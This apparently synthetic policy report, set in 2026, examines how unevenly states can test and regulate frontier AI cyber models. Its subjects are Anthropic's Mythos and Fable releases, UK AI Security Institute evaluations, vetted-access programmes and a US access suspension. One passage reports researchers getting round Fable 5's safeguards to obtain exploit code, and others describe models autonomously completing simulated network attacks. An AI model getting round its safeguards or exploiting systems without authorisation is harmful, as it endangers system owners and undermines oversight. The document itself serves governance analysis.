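# Unequal capacity to regulate frontier AI between the Global North and the Global South, and its consequences for cyber governance

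## What a state needs in order to regulate frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, which are programs that let a model carry out long tasks by itself. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to release it to the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, mostly American, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic said that Mythos could find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in every major operating system and web browser. Banks and ministries in every country run that software, so most governments had reason to worry about the model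 but no means of testing it.

The Indonesian analyst Tuhu Nugraha writes in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* that a country outside the first circle has less information and less time to prepare, and little say in what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable.

Both disadvantages affect cyber governance, which is the set of laws, supervisory rules, technical standards and international norms that deal with attacks on computer systems and defence against them. It includes, for example, a central bank's rule on how quickly banks must repair known flaws, and the norms that states have negotiated at the United Nations. Much of it is older than frontier AI.

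Global North and Global South are loose political names for richer and poorer states. The terms are disputed because they don't match geography, wealth or technical strength: Australia counts as North, while the rich Gulf states and China, which builds some of the world's strongest models, count as South. The division also didn't determine who could use Anthropic's Mythos model. In April 2026, Australian and South Korean financial regulators were monitoring Mythos without access to it, according to Republic World's *Regulators Monitor Anthropic's Mythos For Banking Risks*. ChinaTechNews's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported that even the US Federal Reserve lacked access for at least three months, although it and the Treasury had summoned the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about the model. It is therefore safer to name specific countries where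 possible.

### From warning to response

To regulate a dangerous capability, a state has to learn that it exists, get access to the model, test it, interpret the results, set and enforce a rule, and respond to the incidents that happen anyway.

To learn of a new AI capability, a state needs contacts more than equipment, because the developer knows about the capability first. Financial regulators depended on Anthropic for details of the cyber flaws that its Mythos model had found. The company agreed to brief leading finance ministries and central banks after Andrew Bailey asked it to, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*. Bailey heads the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, a body of financial regulators from the G20 countries. A state can instead require developers to report dangerous capabilities, but only developers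 within its legal reach.

A regulator also has to know who in its own country is exposed, and many regulators do not. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* reported on a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance that included 130 central banks and financial authorities. Only 24% of the authorities collected data on how their industry uses AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years.

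States gain access to frontier models through law or bargaining. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models on the European market, run its own evaluations and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The United Kingdom relies on agreements with companies. In a June 2026 executive order, the United States asked developers to let government agencies test models before release, but compliance is voluntary. A country without a law like the EU's has to bargain for access, and if its market is small, it has little leverage.

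Developers also worry about leaks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends safeguards that include screened personnel, secure document rooms, audit trails and non-disclosure agreements. A testing body needs the staff and premises to implement them.

Testing then takes specialists to build the tests. A cyber evaluation is a structured test of how well a model can find software flaws, exploit them or carry out a simulated attack. By mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, had 96 short cyber tasks as well as simulated networks that experts had built. Staff had timed human professionals on more than a third of the short tasks to establish how hard the tasks were.

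The computing needed to test a model on cyber tasks costs less than one might expect. Testers limit it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, with a limit of 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network at roughly $85 with Anthropic's earlier models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Five attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost $4,800 at $10 per attempt. The institute warns that totals grow because reliable estimates need many tasks and repeats, and that stronger models may cost more per token. Most governments could still pay sums of this order, but specialists and permission to run the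 model are harder to obtain.

A state needs officials who can interpret test results, because a model's score depends partly on how it is tested. When the AI Security Institute raised the token budget from 10 million to 50 million, models solved about 8% of its tasks for the first time. In the institute's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase could put the model above a capability threshold, the level of measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. An official who receives only a percentage therefore has to know to ask about the token budget, the number of attempts and whether the model's safeguards were switched on.

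Developers face the same difficulty. In the system card (safety report) for its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic acknowledged that its judgements of capability rest increasingly on subjective assessment. Because the model had reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests for catastrophic risk, Anthropic had to rely more on noisy trends and reports from its own staff. A regulator who accepts the developer's conclusion is therefore relying on a good deal of opinion as well as measurement.

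To make rules, a state needs lawyers, a statute and someone within its jurisdiction to regulate. A government that hosts no frontier developer can still set duties for its own banks, power companies and ministries without access to the model. It then relies on other people's measurements to decide how strict to be. Financial regulators generally hold firms responsible for harm even when a supplier built the AI, although the Cambridge survey found that this position is harder to apply to autonomous systems that outside vendors manage.

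Enforcement requires inspectors and penalties large enough to matter to a company. It is hardest with open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run them. After release, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards.

Incident response relies on skills that predate frontier AI. In 2017 a computer worm infected more than 200,000 computers worldwide and disrupted hospitals across England until a researcher found a way to switch it off. Chatham House concludes from such crises that countries need technical authority, trusted information and private channels to one another and to companies. A state can start building all of these without access to a frontier model. But responders also need to know what the newest models can do, and Chatham House judges that most decision-makers lack this information.

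### What each level of access reveals

Access differs in its timing, its terms, and how much of the model a tester can examine. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds partial information about the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next token, and can include some retraining on the tester's own data. White-box access covers the whole model. They match these levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which does not itself specify what each standard requires.

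The public service gives the shallowest level of access. Any state can buy it, but testers can reach the model only through the developer's safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic made generally available in September 2026, has the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 but blocks some sensitive cybersecurity and biology work. If Fable fails a hacking task, an outside tester will struggle to tell whether it was blocked or lacked the ability. Rate limits can also leave too few attempts for a sound estimate. Attackers also get access to the service at the same time as testers. When Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026, there was no public service to test.

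Trusted access programmes remove some of the blocks for vetted users, giving them cyber capabilities that the developer denies to everyone else. A bank or national cyber agency with this access can search its own systems for flaws and see much more of what the model can do. However, it usually learns little about the model's internals, and the developer decides who qualifies and for what work. A tester who wants to measure the upper limit of a model's ability would ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used such a version in its own tests of biological risk.

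Testers who get a model before release have influence because the developer can still change its safeguards. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic described, in September 2025, giving government researchers models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, and that it changed its defences in response to what they found. How much testers learn depends heavily on how long they have. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

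Voluntary access of this kind can also lapse, even for a skilled institute. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK institute test it first. This was the first time it had done so with one of its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold further models from the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

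Access to a model's weights allows the deepest examination. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out which techniques each kind of access permits. Black-box testers can run sets of questions and try attacks by hand or by automated trial and error. Only testers who can work on the weights, directly or through a secure interface, can use the model's internal signals to search for failures, study the mechanisms behind a behaviour, or fully retrain the model to bring out dormant abilities.

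An auditor who has a model's weights still needs documents on its training data, its development methods and the developer's own test results. The frontier models that prompted the alarm in April 2026 were also closed. On the UK institute's cyber tests, the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. A state that tests only open-weight models can study them in full, but it will be several months behind the frontier, and by then attackers can download the same models.

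### The UK institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK institute was less than three years old when it tested Mythos. The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued that AI companies should not "mark their own homework". The United States founded its own institute the same month. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, several governments agreed to form a network of these institutes, and the network later ran joint tests.

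Governments set up the institutions faster than they gained access to models, and in April 2024 many companies had still not shared their most advanced models before release. In 2025 both founding bodies dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was renamed again in October 2026.

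The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported two kinds of test. In one, capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. The institute grades these challenges at four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technically minded beginners to tasks for experts, who typically have ten or more years' experience. Mythos made five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt at the two lower levels and up to 50 million at the two higher ones. It succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

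The other test used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must link many steps into one attack. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. No model had done so before. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control equipment. The institute did not conclude that Mythos is weak against industrial systems, because the model had stalled in the office-computing part of the network.

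The test probably understates what Mythos could do, because its performance was still rising when the token budget ran out. But the ranges had no active defenders and few of the usual security tools, and the model began with a foothold inside the network and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it had access to them, and would not say whether it could break into well-defended ones. Mythos succeeded in three of only ten attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

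The evaluation scores gave a bank supervisor in a country without access an independent reason to take Anthropic's warning seriously, and the accompanying advice (installing security updates promptly, controlling who has access, configuring systems securely and keeping full logs) applies anywhere. But the supervisor could not learn from the evaluation which real products had flaws or whether local banks ran them, because the institute had tested the model on simulated targets.

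The results also dated quickly. In May the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be due to chance. The "Cooling Tower" result is better evidence of progress, since no model had finished that range before. The six longest tasks in the institute's short suite would each take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, so the suite could no longer measure the limit of the model's ability.

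The institute is now adding active defences to its ranges. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) also consider tests with active defences necessary, but find that they are much more complex and expensive to build and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. A state that starts a testing programme now has to begin with these harder tests if it wants to measure the strongest models.

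## Who was given access to the strongest cyber models in 2026

In April 2026 private companies chose who could use the strongest cyber models. By the end of June the US government had forced Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two models, and had then approved the American organisations that regained access to one of them. Other governments that wanted access had to ask the companies, the US government or both.

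### Project Glasswing and its expansion

Anthropic opened Project Glasswing on 7 April with roughly 50 organisations and named about a dozen of them. Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) lists those three, and Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful AI* adds Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Nvidia. All ten are American, and most of them make or maintain software and equipment used worldwide. Choosing them made sense if the aim was to fix widely shared flaws quickly, but it left foreign governments to learn about those flaws second-hand.

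OpenAI took applications instead of inviting partners. It had started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber earlier in the year, and on 14 April it added tiers that gave users stronger capabilities if they passed stricter verification (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). The highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer security requests than the public model. On 7 May OpenAI offered its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source told Axios that the new model was roughly on par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). By that account, Anthropic's lead had lasted about a month, although both models were still closed to the public.

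On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). It had worked on the expansion with its existing partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government. The new organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Many supplied software that other organisations depend on, and the expansion also brought in organisations from the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors.

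Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It didn't present this figure as a formal entry rule, but such a rule would exclude most national institutions. Fewer than 20 countries have 100 million inhabitants, so a power company or central bank that serves only its own country could rarely qualify. An international supplier could qualify wherever it was based. Belgium has about 12 million people, but two of the new members are based there: Swift, the network that banks use for payment messages, and Euroclear, which settles securities trades.

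Anthropic did not publish the list of countries. The Financial Times named 14, according to Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India*. Eight are European (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. India is the only one usually counted as Global South. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* attributes the same list plus the United Kingdom to the Financial Times. Some of the new members, such as the identity-management company Okta, are American. Adding the United Kingdom and the United States brings the total to 16, so the list may be complete.

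As far as public reports show, no organisation from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia has joined since. This is only weak evidence that none has, because Anthropic does not publish its full membership and some partners may prefer to stay quiet. Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil each have well over 100 million people, so population alone would not explain their institutions' absence.

India had to lobby for its place, and its government and technology companies held talks with US officials. Business Today cites a Bloomberg report that the technology companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services and the national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, would get the model. Selected organizations couldn't always use the model immediately. Business Today and Mint list the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the bodies with access, but The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing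 to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that the agency was apparently still negotiating terms.

Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but even the enlarged programme included only about 200 organisations. The company also expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It said it planned to extend Glasswing much further geographically, but gave no date.

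Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (9 June 2026) argued that selective access had created a new centre of power, because a defender's advantage now depended on whether an AI company let it use a model, as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. Three days later, the US government showed that it could overrule the companies.

### The order of 12 June and its reversal

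On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. On the evening of 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either version, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone but left its other models available.

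The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got Fable to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic says it then gave the same problems to weaker models. Several of these, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration code.

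If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order gave little protection, because foreign attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders could not judge between the two positions. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the administration had cited possible misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries.

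On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for what a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners". All were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, and a source told Reuters that there were more than 100 of them. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had been able to use Mythos earlier that month. The administration did not explain how it vetted the organisations or why it chose them.

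OpenAI said the same day that, at the administration's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 as a preview to government-approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but wrote that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as Fatimah reported.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July with an additional filter, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Foreign members of Glasswing were worse off than the general public. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its remaining domestic and international partners. The next day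 it announced that both models were back, but did not specify whether foreign partners had regained Mythos.

Foreign users lost access to a publicly sold model for 19 days, without notice and for reasons they could not examine. They could use older models instead, so the practical damage was probably small. A bank or ministry that had built its defences around Fable or Mythos would still have to plan for another interruption.

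### The US framework for access before release

On 2 June, ten days before the order, the administration had issued an executive order on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the US government examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is in practice a licensing system. The events of June support that reading, because a developer may decline a test but now knows that the Commerce Department can use export controls to force a model off the market.

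To get its models back on sale, Anthropic promised to give US agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its technical staff would work beside the government's testers on those models. The company also promised to investigate serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting round safeguards) and notify the government quickly, to share its threat reports before publication, and to set aside computing power for government tests. It would also take part in a software vulnerability clearinghouse that the executive order set up.

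These promises were made only to the US government. Anthropic wrote that the arrangement might offer the beginnings of a template for global coordination, but other states receive the early warning only if Anthropic or the US government chooses to share it.

### The rules in force in December 2026

In October Anthropic began taking applications for its Mythos models under published rules, having previously invited partners. OpenAI had taken applications from the start. A security team in Kenya or Peru can now read what it has to prove. Neither company's rules list excluded countries, but applicants need an account with the developer or with a cloud service that offers its models, so those in a country where none of these sells its services still cannot get access. The programme pages give no approval figures by country, so they don't show how many applicants from poorer countries succeed.

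Anthropic's scheme is the Cyber Verification Program. It began with a single level of access to the company's ordinary Opus and Sonnet models, and since 6 October it has had three tiers that also include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Organisations and individuals can apply, including researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software. The company aims to decide within two days.
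- **Red Team Access** covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and the development of working exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- **Specialized Access** covers high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no target date.

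Under the joint review, a national grid operator in Brazil that wanted to test its network at the highest tier would have to explain its plans to Anthropic, and the US government would help decide whether to grant access. Most such operators won't need this tier, because Anthropic recommends Defense Access for them.

Identity checks get stricter with each tier. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also have background checks, devices it controls and phishing-resistant login methods. An in-house team needs proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for a year. An independent testing firm can qualify with full membership of FIRST, an international association of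 incident response teams, or with recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Smaller firms without such proof need at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Organisations in countries with few certified testers will find these requirements harder to meet, although none of them refers to nationality.

In every tier, Anthropic leaves its biology safeguards on and forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse. A ministry that scans its own systems would therefore leave a record of their weaknesses with a foreign company, unless it qualified for an exemption. Anthropic is preparing an option that lets eligible customers store the data themselves.

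Price is a smaller obstacle than getting approval. For a million tokens, Anthropic charges Mythos 5.2 customers at least $8 for input and $40 for output, according to its page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November, costs $20 and $100 for the same amounts, according to C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber, una inteligencia artificial capaz de hallar fallas críticas*. At those rates, a job with 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens costs $120 with Mythos and $300 with GPT-6 Cyber. A small agency could afford to start at these prices, though a large programme would cost far more.

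OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak, with two tiers introduced in August. Individuals aged 18 or over and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue. Individuals must have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and adds models trained specifically for hacking work. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval, and OpenAI has so far given it only to selected Red customers. The company rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

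OpenAI judges applicants partly on their ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This criterion gives the company a lot of discretion, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. When OpenAI described the programme in May, its safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties.

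The gap between OpenAI's tiers is very large for the most sensitive work. The company gave its models a set of requests that included building chains of exploits and bypassing login checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that GPT-5.6 Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95% of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% without it. OpenAI picked these requests because they are sensitive, so the figures don't measure how useful Blue is for everyday defence. But a foreign agency with Blue approval has learned very little about what a Red customer can do.

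Anthropic's own results suggest that which safeguards are lifted now matters more than which model a defender uses. With safeguards off, Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench. Mythos 5.1, which the company had restricted in September, scored 61.7%, and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. A verified defender who can't get Mythos may therefore lose less than its reputation suggests, although each access tier lifts only some of the safeguards.

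Some organisations can also benefit from a restricted model without controlling it. Since 21 August, customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model other instructions, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The company is building Mythos into other firms' security products in the same way. This may be the most practical route for a country with few specialists, but it doesn't let a government measure what the model can do.

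Anthropic and OpenAI have both started to subsidise poorly funded defenders, beginning in the United States. Anthropic committed up to $15 million to US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. OpenAI offered Daybreak to American groups such as community banks, local governments and nonprofits, and said it intended to extend the offer to partner countries.

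### Access for companies and access for regulators

A company that uses a cyber model to find flaws in its own software doesn't thereby show its regulator what the model could do to every firm the regulator supervises, or whether the developer's safeguards work. JPMorganChase was an early Glasswing partner, while the Federal Reserve, which supervises it, still lacked access. The South Korean members that the Financial Times named in June, Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, were also all companies.

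Only a few state bodies have been given the models to test. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute to evaluate its abilities and safeguards, according to SecurityBrief UK. The US and UK governments also tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June. The British institute lost its place as a tester with Mythos 5.1 in September, and the EU had to negotiate for access despite its legal powers.

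The published programmes do not meet this need well. Anthropic accepts government red teams, but its standard approval covers work on an organisation's own code and infrastructure. Under that approval, a central bank could check its own payment system but would probably need further permission to examine a commercial bank's. OpenAI has an application form for governments, but says Red, its stronger tier, is available only to approved businesses and enterprises, so it is unclear whether a ministry or regulator can get it. Neither programme offers a regulator the helpful-only version or the information about safeguards that a full evaluation requires.

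The table lists the main decisions in order. "Public" means anyone who could buy the service, with its safeguards on.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | OpenAI's most strictly verified users; CAISI and the UK institute for testing | OpenAI |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | OpenAI |
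| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once they met security requirements | Anthropic, after working with the US government |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Public | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody | US government barred foreign nationals; Anthropic then switched off both |
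| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 US organisations | US government |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 preview | Selected partners | OpenAI, with US government approval |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | Public, worldwide | Anthropic, after the US lifted its controls |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6 Cyber | Organisations with Daybreak Red | OpenAI |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 inside Claude Security | Enterprise customers, who receive only findings and repairs | Anthropic |
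| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Public | Anthropic |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | A small set of vetted organisations | Anthropic |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with fewer blocks | Verified applicants in three tiers | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | OpenAI |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Public | Anthropic |
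| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists | Anthropic, with the US government for the top cyber tier |
| By late November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Public; fewer refusals with Daybreak Red | OpenAI |

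## How large the capacity gap between countries is

Since October 2026, security teams in most countries have been able to apply for restricted cyber models under published rules. To benefit from approval, a government needs people who can test models, laws that let it act on the results, and enough ordinary cyber defence to cope with attacks in the meantime. No index covers all three, so any estimate of the capacity gap between countries must combine sources that cover different countries and years.

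### Testing capacity

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contains the most recent comparison, which covers 24 countries. The conference is a China-based organisation that brings together internet companies, officials and researchers. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference itself, and the contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. China is one of the 24 countries, so the writers were partly judging their own government, although they published no overall scores or rankings.

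The researchers measured readiness with 22 indicators built from 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They looked for evidence in laws, official websites and company documents up to 31 August 2026, and placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. They describe the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave, is one example. A country reaches the second tier if its institutions have published both red-team results for particular models and test results for whole AI systems or agents. A country without red-team results can also reach that tier if it has the system test results, official guidance on testing and a procedure for assessing models before deployment.

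The table gives the main results. The last column shows a calculated minimum. Of the 24 countries, 13 are high-income, so if only five countries have an arrangement, at least eight high-income countries lack it.

| Indicator | Countries with stable arrangements (of 24) | High-income countries without them (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating AI standards | 16 | 0 or more |
| Continuous monitoring of AI risks | 16 | 0 or more |
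| Taking part in international bodies and shared testing methods | 14 | 0 or more |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 | At least 2 |
| Red teaming and tests of whole systems | 9 at most | At least 4 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 | At least 6 |
| Staff, money and oversight for the government's own AI governance | 7 | At least 6 |
| Reporting of AI incidents and near misses | 6 | At least 7 |
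| Registers and audits of AI systems | 6 | At least 7 |
| Controls on deployment | 5 | At least 8 |
| Rules for training data, supply chains and open models | 5 | At least 8 |

Most rich countries in the sample therefore also lack stable deployment controls and incident reporting. The standard for deployment controls is strict. A country must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a government with a good law but no occasion to use it would not reach the second tier.

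Fewer than 40% of countries are rated as having red-teaming capacity, and even this figure probably overstates how many governments can test a frontier model. A country can earn the rating through the work of a university or company, and the tests need not involve hacking or a frontier model. A country whose only skilled testers work for an AI developer could qualify, even though its regulator would have to rely on what that developer reports.

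The income groups follow the World Bank's classification. The high-income group includes Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye and Vietnam are upper-middle-income. Only Egypt, Ethiopia and India represent lower-middle- and low-income countries.

High-income countries were ahead overall, with stronger rules, safety research, testing and specialised bodies. Upper-middle-income countries and the three poorest countries were substantially behind and about level with each other. Upper-middle-income countries had made progress on institutions and risk monitoring, but were weaker on accountability and international coordination. The three poorest countries' biggest weaknesses were in testing and accountability.

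The near-tie between the two poorer groups deserves little weight. The lowest group has only three countries, so each one strongly affects the result, and India has a far larger software industry than Ethiopia. China probably raises the upper-middle-income result. The researchers also chose countries partly for how much public information was available. This tends to exclude governments that publish little, some of which may have almost nothing in place. Bangladesh, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan are all missing, so the gap is probably wider worldwide than in this sample.

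A state body that tests models is a more direct sign of evaluation capacity, and few developing countries have one. In January 2025 India announced an AI Safety Institute that works through partner universities and research bodies. Kenya had no institute when it took part in the first meeting of the international network of institutes in November 2024. Brazil began with legislation, and in December 2024 its Senate passed a bill under which the data protection authority would coordinate AI regulation. China has the Beijing institute that helped write the World Internet Conference study and has published its own set of safety tests.

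Neither the British nor the Indian institute can legally force a developer to hand over a model. The British institute's advantage comes from money, specialist staff and working relationships with developers. None of the three Indian organisations named as Mythos recipients in June 2026 had the job of testing models for a regulator.

An institute's existence is also weak evidence of its strength. The World Internet Conference researchers treated having an institute as one of seven facts under the heading of coordination and regulation, and a country could reach the second tier under that heading without one.

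### Laws and institutions

More countries have written rules for AI than can test it. Institutions and organisation was the strongest of the six areas in the World Internet Conference study. Countries had stable arrangements there in 51% of cases, compared with 34% for technical safety and evaluation.

In a larger survey of countries' AI rules, the average score out of 100 was 55 in the Global North, 27 in the Global South and about 35 worldwide. The survey, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), covered 135 countries. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa published it, with some of the funding coming from Canadian and British public money.

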